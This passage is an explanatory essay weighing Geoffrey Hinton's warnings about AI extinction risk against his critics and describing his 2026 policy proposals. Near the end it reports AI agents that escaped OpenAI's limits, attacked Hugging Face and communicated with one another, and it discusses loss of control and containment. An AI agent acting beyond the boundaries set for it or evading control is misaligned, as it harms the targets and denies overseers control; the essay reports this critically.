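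Naughton held Hinton in high regard but was sceptical about superintelligence. On 25 October, in an edition collected in Memex's *Wednesday 30 October, 2024* (2024), he recommended an essay by the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who attacked talk of "superhuman" AI, whether meant to excite people or terrify them. Naughton called it "a refreshing perspective on the current ballyhoo about 'super intelligence'". On 7 October, the day before the prize, he had praised an essay by Rob Nelson, who warned that confident predictions expressed as probabilities give "a rational sheen to the most unhinged speculation". Naughton did not aim either recommendation at Hinton, though Hinton is among the best-known people who attach a probability to human extinction.

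### What his character can and cannot show

Leaving a job can be evidence of sincerity if someone who was only pretending wouldn't give up so much. A young engineer who gives up millions in unvested shares to warn about AI provides strong evidence. Hinton's departure was weaker evidence because he was past the usual retirement age, found the work increasingly difficult and had sold his company long before. But he also said publicly that his life's work might turn out to be a disaster, which few eminent scientists do lightly, and he no longer had an employer to please, so there is little reason to doubt that he meant what he said.

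Naughton's praise is further evidence of Hinton's sincerity, though part of it rests on one lunch and a shared bereavement. Being wise about grief doesn't make Hinton right about AI. Naughton's remark about his resolution is more relevant, because Hinton was right about neural networks when most experts thought he was wrong. That success shows good judgement about which methods will work, but it doesn't show that he can predict what societies will do with the results. The stubbornness that helped him then could also keep him attached to a mistaken forecast.

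Hinton has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress, so his record gives no simple reason to think his warnings are too strong or too weak. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and many cannot find enough. He made the opposite mistake about general intelligence, which he had thought was decades away. In an interview with CBS (2025), he said AI had developed "even faster" than he expected.

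### Doubts about the forecast, and his replies

In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong." Hinton had estimated a 10 to 20 per cent risk of AI destroying humanity within the next few decades. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that Huang called the figure "not grounded on science", and that Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk and not predicting anything specific. Hinton said people would not get on a bus if they heard it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

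Huang sells the chips that AI companies buy, so he has an obvious interest in dismissing the danger, but his complaint about the number is fair. When Lazarus pressed him for a figure in 2023, Hinton offered what he called a very sloppy version of Pascal: someone who faces two alternatives and understands very little should say 50 per cent. The result depends on how a person divides up the possibilities. If they are extinction, a lasting loss of control without extinction, and safety, the same rule puts the chance of extinction at one in three. Hinton's later estimate of 10 to 20 per cent is also a personal judgement, because there are no past superintelligences on which to base a probability.

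Hinton's bus comparison shows that a danger need not be likely to deserve attention. It doesn't establish that the chance is anywhere near 10 per cent, and people board buses every day at much lower risk. The comparison also doesn't fit well with his own views. A passenger can wait for the next bus, but Hinton thinks AI development will not stop and that humanity needs to make it safer.

Vallor doubts that today's systems should be compared with human minds at all, since they cannot feel pain, fear or love and have no sense of their place in the world. Hinton's argument can still hold, because it requires a system that pursues goals competently, and a chess program can beat a grandmaster without wanting anything in the human sense.

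Disconnect, a blog critical of the technology industry, objected that skill at building AI gives Hinton no special authority on its social consequences. It also accused him of neglecting present harms, including environmental damage and the use of AI against marginalised people. In May 2023 he had told CNN that such concerns "weren't as existentially serious". That is true by definition if the alternative is extinction, but governments still have to decide how to divide their attention between a certain harm and an uncertain catastrophe. He has since said more about economic harm. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted in September 2025 that rich people would use AI to replace workers, and he blamed "the capitalist system" rather than the technology. Ted Chiang, whose essay Naughton had praised in 2023, makes much the same argument.

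Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes an essay in which James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, raised a political objection. He noted that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it, and argued that once the public accepts its arrival as inevitable, "we stop asking whether it should be built". Hinton had left the industry, so the charge of self-interest does not apply to him, but the point about inevitability does. When a scientist of his standing says a pause has no chance, he makes it a little easier for politicians not to attempt one.

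Hinton's best reply to his critics is that some of what they dismissed has come true. In October 2026 he told the *Guardian* that only a few years earlier, people had thought the idea of AI agents going rogue and communicating with one another was science fiction. "And it's all happened," he said. The *Guardian* presented the remark alongside an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by agents that had escaped OpenAI's limits. Such an attack makes the early steps of his argument more credible, because it shows that systems can pursue a task beyond the boundaries people set. It is much weaker evidence that a future system could defeat every attempt to regain control.

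### Hinton in 2026

In 2023 Hinton said he wished he had a simple solution, but he didn't. By 2026 he had several proposals. One, which builds on his old example of the mother and baby, is that developers should give AI "maternal instincts" so that it wants to protect people even when it is far more intelligent than they are. Nobody knows how to do this reliably, and evolution took a very long time to produce a mother's care for her child.

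His proposals for governments are more practical. On 13 October 2026 he, Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of other scientists published an open letter asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking and record containment failures. According to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he had called a week earlier for a system like the approval of new drugs. A developer would have to present evidence that a powerful model was safe, and independent experts would assess the evidence before release. Companies now largely release models first and deal with problems afterwards. Such a scheme could favour big firms, as Altman's licences might have done, but Hinton had no AI laboratory to protect when he proposed it.

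He still does not expect AI development to stop, and he does not reject the technology. He described discussing a thirty-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, which took minutes to design and run experiments that would once have taken him a week. But he wants the companies to slow down. In November 2026 he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity, almost the same words he had used to Lazarus in 2023. He was glad that Anthropic warned about the dangers of its own products, but he was not convinced by its argument for continuing in case China got there first.

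Hinton thinks governments may have only one or two years to prepare. He had recently briefed US senators privately and came away slightly more optimistic, though he recognised that those who attended were already the most worried. The European Union took more than three years to enact its AI law after proposing it.
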